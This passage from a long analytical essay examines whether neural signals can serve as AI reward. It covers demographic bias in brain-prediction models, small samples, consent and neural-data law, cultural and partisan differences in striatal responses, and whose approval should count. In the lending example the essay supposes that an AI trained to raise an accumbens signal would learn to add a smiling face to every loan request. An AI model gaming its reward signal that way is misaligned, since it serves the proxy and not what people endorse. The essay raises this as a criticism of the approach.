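A follow-up preprint by Fields, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), *Racialized Heteroscedasticity in Neuroimaging Features, Behavior Measures, and Neuroimaging-Based Predictive Models*, complicates this result. They analysed 4,736 children from the same study that supplied Li and colleagues' younger group. Their models could predict 20 measures. For 18 of these, the average squared error was larger for Black children, but for 15 the correlation between predicted and actual scores was higher for them.

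Both can be true at once. Suppose a score y equals a brain measure x plus unrelated variation e, and the model has learned this relation perfectly. The average squared error is then the variance of e, while the correlation is

r = √[Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))]

If one group has variances of 1 for x and 4 for e, its error is 4 and its correlation is 0.45. If another has variances of 4 and 8, its error is 8 and its correlation is 0.58. The model has learned the same relation for both groups, but the second has both a larger error and a higher correlation. Fields and colleagues found greater variance among Black children in much of the fMRI data and in most behavioural scores, and they suggest that unequal exposure to stress and hardship may contribute. So some of the gap that Li and colleagues found may reflect differences in variance rather than a model fitted to white brains. If a developer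 used the predictions as rewards, the larger errors would still make that group's contribution less reliable.

People can also differ from the sample in ways other than race. Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, trained models to tell high scorers from low scorers on 16 cognitive tests. The models beat chance on 14 of them, but they kept misclassifying the same people. In the training sample, people with more education tended to score higher, and the models had learned this association along with the ability being tested. They often classed high scorers with little education as low scorers. Age and race showed similar patterns, although nobody had given the models this information.

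The failures carried over to other datasets. When Greene and colleagues trained a model on the people whom models usually classified correctly in one dataset, it did worse than chance on the misclassified people in another. Reversing its two-way classifications made them right 64% of the time in one pair of datasets and 76% in another, which means the original classifications were right only 36% and 24% of the time. The errors were stable, so more scans of the same person would not fix them.

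These studies predicted lasting traits, not approval, from how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together during rest or a task. A neural approval signal would come from a brief response to a particular output. Training a decoder on each person's own recordings should also avoid much of the problem. But a shared decoder could easily make the same kind of mistake. Some brain rhythms slow with age, so if the older volunteers in a sample happened to dislike chatbots, the decoder could learn to treat a slow rhythm as disapproval. It would then misread a 75-year-old who was delighted.

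There are also reasons for optimism. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) argue that models predicting people's traits from brain data can still work across diverse real-world datasets (*Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*), though a prediction that holds on average can still fail for some people. Some disparities also seem to have technical causes. In *Improving racial fairness in brain age models using style-transfer synthesis*, Banchieri, Zemlyanker and Iglesias (2026) studied models that estimate a person's age from a structural brain scan. They converted each scan into a synthetic image with standardised contrast and resolution, which reduced racial disparities even in models trained on a single group. Since each synthetic image was made from the person's own scan, part of the original disparity probably came from the appearance of the scans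 rather than from people's brains.

Researchers could run tests like these on approval decoders, but they would need far more people than the current experiments include.

### What a small sample misses

If a group makes up a share p of the population, the chance that a random sample of n people includes none of its members is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Experiments on training AI with brain signals have included samples of 12, 21 and 25 people. The last two rows of this table show how many people a sample needs to bring the chance of missing a group below 5%.

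| People recorded | Chance of missing a group that is 5% of the population | Chance of missing a group that is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 89% |
| 21 | 34% | 81% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | Below 0.1% | 5% |

If a population consisted of 20 groups of equal size, a random sample of 25 people would miss five or six groups on average. Including only one member of a group adds little, because one person can't show what its members have in common or how they differ. A random sample of 25 has a 64% chance of including at most one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

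These figures are also too optimistic, because no laboratory draws its volunteers at random. If the equipment works for everyone else but for only half of this group, the group's share of usable recordings falls from 5% to about 2.6%, and the chance that 25 usable recordings include no one from the group rises from 28% to 52%. Recruitment and consent can lower the share further.

Most of these experiments set out to show that a method can work at all, and small samples are fine for that. A missing group also matters less if its members would have responded much like everyone else, but researchers can't tell whether they would have from a sample that includes none of them.

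### Consent and the law

Excluding people who refuse consent differs from other exclusions because the refusal may itself express values that the AI is supposed to learn. Santaniello and colleagues left two participants out of their analysis because of technical difficulties or because they did not consent to the release of their neural data. Someone who refuses to release this data probably cares more than average about privacy.

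Suppose 30% of people strongly object to AI systems using private information. If 20% of these objectors and 60% of everyone else would agree to a brain recording, objectors would make up only 12.5% of the volunteers. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not change that share. The AI would learn how much privacy matters mainly from people who were willing to share their brain data.

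Some people will also be missing from a sample because they have good reason to mistrust researchers, even when the equipment works perfectly for them. *Equity, diversity, and inclusion in developmental neuroscience* says that biased research has harmed marginalised communities and increased their mistrust of scientists, and that researchers have too often regarded Black and brown people as too "challenging" to recruit.

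Paying raters would bring in some people who wouldn't volunteer, but inferring paid raters' emotions might be illegal in the European Union. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has no exception for workers who agree. Whether it covers a paid rater in an EEG headset depends on what counts as a workplace and as an emotion. Under the European Commission's guidelines, "workplace" is broad enough to cover self-employed people doing tasks for an organisation, so hiring raters as contractors probably wouldn't avoid the ban.

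The word "emotion" is more open to dispute. The Act's preamble lists satisfaction as an example of an emotion, and Zhang and colleagues' decoder sorts recordings into "Satisfied" and "Unsatisfied". A company that used a similar decoder on its raters in Paris would probably break the law. A decoder that detects only whether someone noticed a mistake looks easier to defend.

The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, which should protect most university experiments. It exempts development work on systems not yet on the market or in use, and a company might claim that its rating sessions qualify because the chatbot is unreleased. That argument seems weak, since the company would already be using the decoder on workers, but courts do not appear to have ruled on it. A cautious company could avoid the law, which is meant to protect Europeans, by hiring its raters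 outside Europe. The reward would then include no data from Europeans.

At least four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Connecticut's change took effect in July 2026. California's privacy law covers employees and lets people limit some uses of sensitive data. Colorado's general privacy law doesn't cover people acting as employees, and it protects neural data only when someone uses or intends to use them for identification. A rater could therefore have fewer rights over her recordings in Colorado than in California.

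UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity, and advises against non-medical use on children and young people. The advice about children and young people seems right, but a developer who follows it will have no neural signals from children, although children use chatbots too.

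### Predicted brains in place of recorded ones

A developer who can't record someone might try to predict that person's response instead. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) presents TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts fMRI responses. It runs a video, a soundtrack and a transcript through existing AI models, combines those models' internal features over time, and predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex and 9,000 deeper in the brain.

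The researchers trained the model on data from 25 people and tested it on 695 others. Four of the 25 supplied 269 of the 452 hours of training data (about 60%), largely by watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films, including *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

During training, the model learns a separate final step for each person. In a tenth of cases it skips that step and uses a shared one for an "unseen subject", which has to predict a response without knowing whose it is. Training penalises the squared difference between prediction and recording. If people respond to the same thing with b₁, b₂ and so on, and their data carry weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the single prediction c with the smallest total penalty is their weighted average:

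c = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose each person's weight is proportional to their recording time, the four heavily scanned people respond with +1, and the other 21 respond with −1. The prediction is then +0.2, although most people responded negatively. This example is simplified, because the four groups of volunteers in the training data saw or heard different material, but it shows how an "average brain" can depend on who spent the longest in the scanner.

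TRIBE v2 is good at predicting average responses. On the test dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice that of a typical participant's own scan. This could be very useful for planning experiments. But a person's scan differs from the average because of both noise and individual differences, and averaging removes both. A model that matches the group average better than a person's scan does may still be a worse guide than that scan to how the person responds.

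TRIBE v2 would also need a lot of work before it could supply the brain term in Donoso's objective. It predicts brain activity, not approval, so someone would still have to decide which activity to count. Its scores for structures below the cortex, which include the ventral striatum, were a third to a half of its scores for the cortex. d'Ascoli and colleagues say the model treats the brain as a passive observer, and that capturing development, illness and the full diversity of the world's population remains a goal.

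*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the predictions also depend on the AI models that process the material first. TRIBE v2 processes text with a version of the language model Llama. If Llama's features were the same for two chatbot replies, TRIBE v2 would predict the same responses to both texts, even if every human reader preferred one of them. A reward based on these predictions would therefore depend partly on how Llama represents the chatbot's replies.

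Researchers have already begun to use such predictions in place of scans. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) describes using TRIBE v2 to generate synthetic fMRI data for training decoders that identify the image a person saw. The researchers turned each picture into a motionless three-second video, which they acknowledge is far from anything in TRIBE v2's training data. They used the model's default setting, which predicts the response of a population without adjusting for the individual. A population-level prediction may be good enough for recognising pictures, because people largely agree about what is in front of them. For approval, a developer also needs to know how people differ.

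When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained the model further on half of each new participant's data, at most an hour, its predictions for those people improved significantly. This adaptation requires a scan, so a woman whose pacemaker keeps her out of the scanner would get the average prediction, and without a recording from her nobody could check how well it fits.

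## Whether different people's brains approve of different things

If people's brains approved of much the same things, it would hardly matter that a woman with a pacemaker gets the average prediction, or that a couple of dozen volunteers represent everyone else. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso hopes that something like this is true. He grants that the cost of brain recording could concentrate it in rich parts of the world, but suggests that grounding AI systems in "the universal mechanisms of human cognition" might partly make up for this by reducing the social and cultural biases that come with training on language.

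He offers this only as a possibility, and he calls brain data "distinctively individual" because researchers have to align recordings from different people before combining them. He thinks training can handle these differences because it can rely on group-level statistics, which tolerate a lot of variation. But group averages, like the ones TRIBE v2 predicts, remove real disagreements along with the noise.

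Donoso also points out that brain data from as few as six or eight people have improved AI models. But those were models of language and hearing, and people probably disagree less about which word they heard than about whether it was the right thing to say.

### Same machinery, different verdicts

People can share the same brain mechanism for approving of things and still approve of different things. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes a theory that explains how, developed by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains instincts that evolution largely fixed, and it produces reward signals. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with almost no useful knowledge and learns from experience, guided by those signals.

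Fixed instincts can respond to things that did not exist when those instincts evolved. Marblestone imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, although his brainstem has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Each starts with many inputs from the learning subsystem, keeps those that improve its predictions, and weakens the rest. Eventually the thought "she saw me get it wrong" can trigger instinctive shame. Someone who grew up in a monastery might feel the same shame after a mistake in front of the abbot, but none in front of the scientist.

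A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Researchers have measured its dopamine neurons responding to how close each note comes to the memorised one. Two birds with the same instinct but different tutors should therefore find different notes rewarding.

Byrnes places the striatum in the learning subsystem and expects most Thought Assessors to be there. If he is right, a developer who records the ventral striatum is recording evaluations that people have learned. The instincts in the hypothalamus and brainstem are probably more alike from person to person, but they don't include a preference about whether a chatbot should be frank about Ana's novel. Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details. Still, people clearly learn much of what they value, so they can share the same brain mechanisms and approve of different things.

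### Forecasting a crowd from a few brains

The best evidence that brains agree comes from neuroforecasting, which uses brain activity in a small group to forecast what a much larger group will choose. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, which makes up much of the ventral striatum, predicted each person's decisions. Only accumbens activity also forecast how well the projects did online weeks later.

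*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) tested whether such forecasts still work for people unlike those in the scanner. The researchers used scans from two earlier experiments. In the first, 32 people read about 36 film projects and decided whether to give real money to each. In the second, 33 people watched 32 science and animal videos, which they could skip after a few seconds. The researchers then recruited new participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 2,956 chose between random pairs of the film projects, and 992 watched 15 seconds of each video and said whether they wanted to continue.

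For each film or video, the researchers averaged the volunteers' brain activity over roughly the first four seconds and tested whether it predicted popularity online. They also ranked the online participants by how similar they were to the scanned group in age, education, employment and other characteristics. The table compares the most similar quarter with the least similar quarter. Each figure is the change in online popularity, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the predictor. Asterisks mark statistically significant results. The two brain columns come from a model that includes both regions.

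| Online group | Volunteers' choices | Accumbens | Medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, closest quarter | 0.44* | 0.61* | −0.27 |
| Films, most distant quarter | 0.28 | 0.64* | −0.27 |
| Videos, closest quarter | 0.07 | 0.47* | −0.27 |
| Videos, most distant quarter | −0.19 | 0.51* | −0.12 |

The accumbens forecasts barely changed when the volunteers were less similar to the people whose preferences were being forecast. The volunteers' own choices forecast the popularity of films only among people similar to them. For videos, their choices didn't forecast preferences even among the most similar quarter of people, so only the film experiment supports the finding that behaviour works when the samples match. Across both experiments, forecasts from behaviour got significantly weaker as the match got worse (p = 0.012), while forecasts from the accumbens did not (p = 0.56).

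Genevsky and colleagues explain this with a model from economics, in which the value of option o to person i has two parts:

U(i, o) = V_shared(o) + V_personal(i, o)

They propose that the accumbens mainly reflects an early emotional reaction that people share. The medial prefrontal cortex then brings in memories, circumstances and longer-term considerations, which vary more between people. If a sample's values differ from the population's, its choices will give a biased forecast, but its early reactions may not.

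This account is plausible, and a forecast from about 30 brains that holds up across nearly 3,000 strangers is impressive. But the forecast falls far short of showing universal approval. The published coefficients imply that accumbens activity alone would correlate at about 0.47 with the films' overall popularity and 0.43 with the videos', and so would account for about a fifth of the variation in each case.

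Individual brains agreed much less than the forecasts suggest. For the film experiment, Genevsky and colleagues report an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of 0.44 in the accumbens. That sounds high, but their statistics match the formula for the reliability of an average over the whole group. If two people's responses typically correlate at ρ, the reliability of an average over n people is

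R = nρ / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With n = 32 and R = 0.44, ρ is only about 0.02, so one volunteer's response to a film was almost useless for predicting another's. The volunteers may have agreed more than this suggests, because responses to a single viewing are noisy and ρ doesn't distinguish noise from differences in taste. The forecasts work because averaging over the whole group brings out a small common component.

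The evidence that responses in the medial prefrontal cortex vary more from person to person is also weak. Agreement between people there was 0.27 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08), which doesn't show that the two regions differ.

The online participants may not have been very different from the volunteers either, since even the most distant quarter came from the same website. The paper lists ethnicity as a characteristic used to divide the online sample, but omits it from its description of the matching. The online groups' preferences also correlated only weakly with how the films and videos had done in the real world, at 0.12 and 0.24. So the preferences the researchers measured depended a good deal on whom they asked and how.

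Genevsky told Dolan (2025), in *Neuroforecasting*, that the findings are most relevant to decisions involving emotional reactions and that the team had tested only two types of market. Dolan adds that it's unclear whether the method would work for ethical trade-offs. Even for consumer choices, *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* found only partial support for the idea that the ventral striatum plays the same role for every kind of reward.

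In the economic model, a signal could also generalise perfectly across people because it leaves out everything they disagree about, which is a problem for learning their values this way. Suppose a comedy has a shared value of 1 for 100 people. The personal part is 0 for 70 of them but −3 for the other 30, because the film mocks their religion. A signal that reflects only the shared part would be 1 for all 100 people, including the 30 for whom the film's total value is −2.

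### Smiles and status across cultures

Accumbens responses sometimes differ between groups. *Neural evidence for cultural differences in the valuation of positive facial expressions* (Park, Tsai and colleagues, 2015) builds on the observation that European Americans value excitement more and calm less than Chinese people do. The researchers, who included Brian Knutson, who co-wrote both forecasting studies, scanned 19 European American and 19 Chinese women as they rated faces with excited or calm expressions. The European Americans' ventral striatum responded more strongly to excited faces relative to calm ones than the Chinese women's did. Tsai told Stanford News (2015) that the expression on a face had more of an impact than the person's ethnicity or gender.

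A chatbot's exclamation marks are similar to an excited smile. A developer who recorded only European Americans might train a chatbot to be more effusive than many Chinese users would like, and would see no sign of the problem in the recordings.

*Cultural variation in neural responses to social but not monetary reward outcomes* (Blevins, Ko and colleagues, 2023), a later study involving some of the same researchers, again found a cultural difference in responses to social rewards but none in responses to money. We would expect this if the machinery is shared and people learn what to apply it to, since Americans and Chinese people have learned much the same thing about money. The difference in valued emotions also affects behaviour. In *Neurocultural evidence that ideal affect match promotes giving* (Park, Blevins and colleagues, 2017), European Americans and Koreans divided money with strangers.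 Both groups trusted and gave more to strangers whose expressions matched the emotions their own culture values.

Responses to status may differ even more sharply. Freeman, Rule and colleagues (2009), in *Culture shapes a mesolimbic response to signals of dominance and subordination*, scanned 17 Americans and 17 Japanese people as they looked at outlines of bodies in dominant or submissive postures. They expected a difference because American culture tends to encourage assertiveness and Japanese culture deference. The caudate nucleus (another part of the striatum) and the medial prefrontal cortex responded more to dominant postures in the Americans and more to submissive ones in the Japanese participants.

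These responses may not measure approval. The caudate responds to unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones, as Freeman and colleagues acknowledge, and participants looked at the pictures without judging them. Perhaps each group paid more attention to the posture that matters more in its own society. If the responses did measure approval, AIs trained on the two groups would learn roughly opposite lessons about status.

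Freeman and colleagues also found that people with stronger responses to dominant postures described themselves as more dominant, with correlations of 0.34 in the right caudate and 0.44 in the medial prefrontal cortex. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers chose these regions because the two groups responded in opposite ways there, and the groups also differed in how they described themselves. Pooling all 34 people would therefore produce some correlation even if brain activity and self-described dominance were unrelated within each country. The questionnaire is also imperfect, because about a fifth of the gap between the groups came from one statement, "I can't come up with new ideas", which sounds more like modesty than submission.

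Other studies found fewer differences. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* compared German and Chinese people who received feedback about their characters, and found no cultural difference in any of ten reward-related regions. This counts against expecting cultural differences in every social reward, but it is not a failed replication of either earlier result, because the task and one of the nationalities were different. *Culture but not gender modulates amygdala activation during explicit emotion recognition* reports a cultural effect in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Yet Asian and European participants used much the same network of regions to recognise emotional faces, and in the study's broader analysis no group difference was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

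Small samples make it hard to trust a result whether it shows a difference between groups or not. With 17 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. Smaller differences will usually be missed, and those that do reach statistical significance will tend to look bigger than they are.

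Ratings are much cheaper to collect than scans, so researchers can compare many more items. *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults* compared how 120 Chinese and 100 American students rated 816 photographs. Chinese and American women differed significantly in how pleasant they found 32% of the pictures, and Chinese and American men differed on 20%. But when the researchers grouped the pictures into nine categories, the women differed only on erotic pictures. The American ratings were collected several years before the Chinese ones. People from two countries may agree about a category overall but disagree about many of the things in it, which matters because an AI has to respond to particular things.

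### Political opponents, sporting rivals and other people's pain

People within a country can disagree just as deeply. In 2020, Yuan Chang Leong and colleagues scanned the brains of 38 Americans with liberal or conservative views on immigration as they watched news clips, campaign advertisements and speeches on the subject. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with interpreting stories, differed between the two groups. It differed most when speakers used risk-related or morally charged language.

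This region isn't one of the usual valuation regions, so the study is better evidence for differences in how partisans understand a video than for differences in how rewarding they find it. The differences in understanding may matter more to a developer, because two people who share every basic value can still respond to the same speech in opposite ways if one sees it as a warning and the other as slander.

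Sport provides a cleaner example for reward itself. In 2011, Mina Cikara and colleagues scanned 18 devoted fans of the Boston Red Sox or the New York Yankees, rival baseball teams, as they watched plays. Activity in the ventral striatum rose when a fan's own team did well. It also rose when the rival team failed, even when it was playing a third team. Fans with a stronger response to the rival's failures said they were more likely to behave aggressively towards its supporters.

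Eighteen people is a small sample, and striking out is a mild misfortune, but the pattern is easy to believe. The same failed swing is rewarding to one group and unpleasant to the other, and presumably the same brain machinery produces both reactions. If a laboratory recruited its volunteers in Boston, the AI would learn that it is good when the Yankees lose. If a developer instead averaged equal numbers of both groups, the result would be close to zero, as though nobody cared about the game.

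People also differ in how they respond to serious harm. In 2013, Jean Decety and colleagues scanned 121 men in prison who looked at pictures of painful injuries and imagined either themselves or someone else being hurt. Men who scored high on a standard measure of psychopathy responded in the usual brain regions when they imagined their own pain, but their response was unusual when they imagined another person's. Among these high scorers, those with the most pronounced interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, had the strongest response in the ventral striatum when they imagined another person's pain.

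They may have enjoyed the thought, though activity in the ventral striatum doesn't prove it. A reward computed from that region would treat the response as approval either way. Whether such approval should count is a moral question that more accurate recordings wouldn't settle.

### Predicting what people choose

The evidence suggests that people's reward responses are most alike for simple goods whose worth they have learned in similar ways, such as money, and perhaps in the first few seconds of reacting to entertainment. Error-related potentials should also generalise fairly well across people where everyone agrees on the goal, as in the games that Xu and colleagues used. Responses to displays of emotion, status, politics and the fortunes of rivals are less likely to match. This is a problem for the universality claim because people often ask chatbots about these subjects. A developer may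 not need brain data from many kinds of people to learn that users dislike losing money, but would need such data to learn how a chatbot should discuss immigration.

Even a perfect forecast of what people choose would not show what they endorse. In the video experiment, the online participants said whether they wanted to keep watching, not whether they would later be glad they had. Genevsky and colleagues propose that the accumbens signal forecasts a crowd's behaviour well because it comes before people bring in their memories, circumstances and longer-term plans. People would also draw on these to decide whether they approve of a choice on reflection. If Genevsky and colleagues are right, the signal that generalises best is one of the worst for learning what people endorse.

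People's choices may reflect their preferences more closely in some places than in others. *Do You Always Choose What You Like?* found that Japanese participants cared less than Americans about whether choices they made in front of others matched what they liked. A developer who checked a neural signal against public choices in both countries would therefore be checking it against something different in each.

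Genevsky and colleagues mention an example from online lending that combines these problems. People are more likely to fund requests for small loans that include a photo of a happy face, which can also increase accumbens activity. A signal from the accumbens could therefore be a good predictor of which loans people will fund. But few lenders would say on reflection that a smile is a good reason to lend, and an AI trained to raise the signal would learn to add one to every request. If Park and colleagues are right about culture, it would also learn to use an excited smile for European American lenders and a calm one for Chinese lenders, without learning which borrowers either group thinks deserve the money.

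## Who ought to be counted

The borrowers in that lending example have more at stake than the lenders, but nobody records their neural signals. Whether to count their approval is a question of standing.

Suppose a care home uses an AI to recommend when to turn off the lights at night, whom to wake for medication, and when to offer a restless resident a sedative. The night staff like quiet corridors. Many residents would rather be awake and a little confused than drugged, though some can no longer say so. The developer wants to train the AI partly on neural approval signals and has to choose whose signals to use.

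### Users, or everyone affected

The simplest rule is to count the people who use the system. They know what they want from it, and on a private matter like Ana's novel it is hard to see who has a better claim. But in the care home the users are the staff, so the AI would probably learn that sedation is good. Baum gives a wider example, a self-driving car that learns from its occupants. Nobody else's values are counted, although other people have to live with the pollution. He cites a finding that energy efficiency per mile can vary by 13% depending on how engineers program such a car, a difference that adds up across a global fleet.

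Counting everyone the system affects would include the residents. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defended a broad version of this rule in 2007. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates his view that a democracy should include everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda".

The word "possible" prevents circular reasoning. Suppose people vote on whether the AI may recommend sedatives, and only those affected by the actual result may take part. The residents should have had a vote if the answer is yes, but perhaps not if it is no, because then nothing changes for them. Nobody could draw up the list of voters until the vote was over. Counting everyone whom any outcome might affect solves this but makes the list enormous. Goodin accepts that the ideal is a worldwide electorate in which everyone votes on everything. He grants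 that this may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people's sympathies are so limited.

He also argues that including too many people costs nothing. If people vote purely on their interests, those with no interest in a proposal will vote at random and won't change the outcome. He notes that this fails if their votes aren't random, and brain responses probably aren't. Suppose 100 residents respond to the sedation policy with −1, while 9,900 people who will never enter the home watch a video of its peaceful corridor and respond with +0.1. The average response is

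(100 × −1 + 9,900 × 0.1) / 10,000 = +0.089

The reward now favours sedation because a mild pleasure that most people share adds up, whereas random reactions would have cancelled out. A developer could give more weight to people with more at stake, which seems right, but someone would then have to judge how much each person has at stake.

If people voted on who counts, somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote, then who takes part in the vote about that, and so on without end. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that this regress arises only if a democratic decision requires an earlier democratic decision to set its rules, a requirement they reject. Their example is a monarch who guarantees everyone a fair and equal say just before handing over power. If the people then deliberate and vote unanimously, their decision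 is democratic even though they never voted on the rule.

A developer's first choice of whom to count doesn't necessarily undermine every later decision. It could still be a bad choice, just as a monarch might give a say only to landowners. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think the right group depends on what makes democracy desirable. Goodin points out that if we instead take existing communities as given, nobody could have objected on democratic grounds when states denied the vote to women, the working classes or Aboriginal Australians. A company relies on the same view when it answers complaints by saying that its customers are its community.

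### All living humans

AI researchers were debating whose values should count long before anyone proposed Donoso's objective. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, to the extent that those wishes agreed. He proposed starting with everyone alive, arguing that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

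Yudkowsky suggests that a programmer who is tempted to build his own values into an AI ask what advice he would give to a programmer whose values he despises. He imagines members of al-Qaeda writing such an AI, and being cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. It would be useless for them to tell an atheist programmer to follow the Qur'an, or for the atheist to tell them to share his views. But each side could advise the other to include everyone in the world.

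Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why it counts only living humans. Including other mammals would fix in advance something that people might reject on reflection, and animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. The account acknowledges that similar reasons would justify counting only the people who build the AI, since their better-informed selves could decide whether to include anyone else. It therefore relies on the fact that living humans, unlike other mammals and the dead, can support or oppose the project, and that "everyone alive" is a simple line for them to agree on.

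This argument is more about keeping the peace than about justice, and it doesn't fit everyone it includes. Babies and uncontacted tribes can't protest about an AI either. Arbital counts them because ignoring powerless living people seems unkind, because they will live in the future the AI shapes, and because their relatives might take offence. A dog will also live in that future for a while, and its owner might take offence too. A comment below the article objects that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to keep them from defecting, whereas equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators.

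In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists hard cases, including embryos, people with severe dementia, and patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, who might count as one person or two. He considers starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to widen the group. People left out at the start might still do well if those counted would want them to.

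Bostrom and Yudkowsky can both hope that reflection will correct a poor starting list, but a reward built from brain responses includes no step for reflection. If the volunteers' brains barely respond to a stranger's sedation, Donoso's objective doesn't account for how they would respond if they knew her. The choice of whom to record therefore matters more for this kind of reward than the starting list does in Yudkowsky's proposal.

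### Competent judges and the developer's appointees

A developer could instead count only people who judge well. John Stuart Mill thought that the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. A nurse who sees the AI recommend a double dose may show an error-related potential when a visitor notices nothing, which is a good reason to record nurses when looking for mistakes. But she can know the right dose without knowing whether a resident should prefer a calm night to a clear head.

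*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, argues for extrapolating the wishes of a chosen part of humankind. Whoever chooses that part must already have some standard of good judgement. Baum similarly argues that anyone who calls crowds wise because they get better results must already have a view about which results are better.

Scanning impartial judges raises a further problem. A good judge who dislikes a defendant notices the dislike and sets it aside. Her impartiality lies in what she does with her reactions, but a recording of her ventral striatum might capture the reaction she set aside, so it would make more sense to ask her for a verdict.

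If nobody decides whose brains count, the developer's appointees count by default. Experiments so far have mostly worked this way. Baum observes that when one person builds an AI and chooses its ethics alone, only that person's views count, and that people who work in AI are disproportionately men from certain backgrounds. Appointment does make somebody answerable, since residents can sue a company that appointed a biased panel but would have nobody to sue over a worldwide average.

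The all-affected principle seems best for the care home, because the residents are the ones who will be drugged or left awake. The case for counting users is strong only when a decision affects few other people, and the case for counting experts is strong only when the question is factual.

### Beings who cannot state a preference

Baum notes that about a quarter of living humans are under 15, and elections exclude them all. Babies and many people with severe cognitive disabilities can't answer surveys. Brain recordings don't require language, so using neural signals could include these people, along with some animals.

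Whether people who cannot speak should be counted depends partly on what the signal is for. If it is evidence of people's interests, newborns are relevant because they have an interest in avoiding pain. In 2015, Rebeccah Slater's group at Oxford scanned ten newborns and ten adults while poking their feet with a blunt rod. Of the 20 brain regions active in the adults, 18 were active in the babies. This doesn't prove that newborns feel pain as adults do, but a developer who accepts such a recording as evidence about an adult needs a reason to ignore it in a baby. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, Tännsjö considers the all-affected principle natural if democracy is a way of aggregating interests. On that view, there is little reason to count only adults who can speak.

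Suppose the signal stands in for a vote. *Defining the demos* (2012) argues that democracy is about people's agency, so only agents can have a vote, and that not every being with interests is an agent. A baby can't weigh options or be held responsible for a choice, which seems a fair reason to leave her out.

But Ana's ventral striatum can't weigh options or answer for a choice either. If the baby's response isn't a vote because it isn't an act, then Ana's response isn't a vote. Unlike the baby, though, Ana can agree to let her signal represent her. Someone who wants to count only speaking adults therefore has to appeal to what those adults have agreed to, because nothing in the recordings separates them from everyone else.

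The evidence argument also has limits, because brain signals are better evidence of a baby's comfort and pain than of interests she doesn't know she has. A vaccination hurts, so her immediate brain response would probably count against it, even though it is in her interest. Yudkowsky worries about a more extreme case, in which a six-month-old's wishes, extrapolated without help from adults, might not include becoming an ordinary human being.

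Goodin recommends guardians for people who can't judge their interests or act on them. A guardian needs to know what is good for the person and be willing to act on it even when the guardian's own interests differ. A guardian might learn from a recording that a silent resident is in pain, and still choose a painful treatment that will help her walk. The guardian has to state this judgement, because a recording of the guardian's own brain might show only relief at the prospect of a quiet night.

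Future generations have no brains to record, so neural signals cannot represent their values. Baum fears that an AI which counts only the present generation could use up resources that later ones will need. Tännsjö argues that excluding distant generations does not breach the all-affected principle. His surprising reason is that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now. If he is wrong, someone alive today will have to represent those people.

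### Patients who answer with their brains

Some people who seem unable to state a preference can express one with help. In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident. When they asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home, her brain activity looked like that of healthy volunteers doing the same.

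Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues tried this with 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness and reported the results in 2010. Five could produce the two patterns on request. One of them, a man nobody had been able to communicate with at his bedside, answered questions by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other. He correctly answered five of six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. On the sixth, the regions the researchers were watching showed almost no activity.

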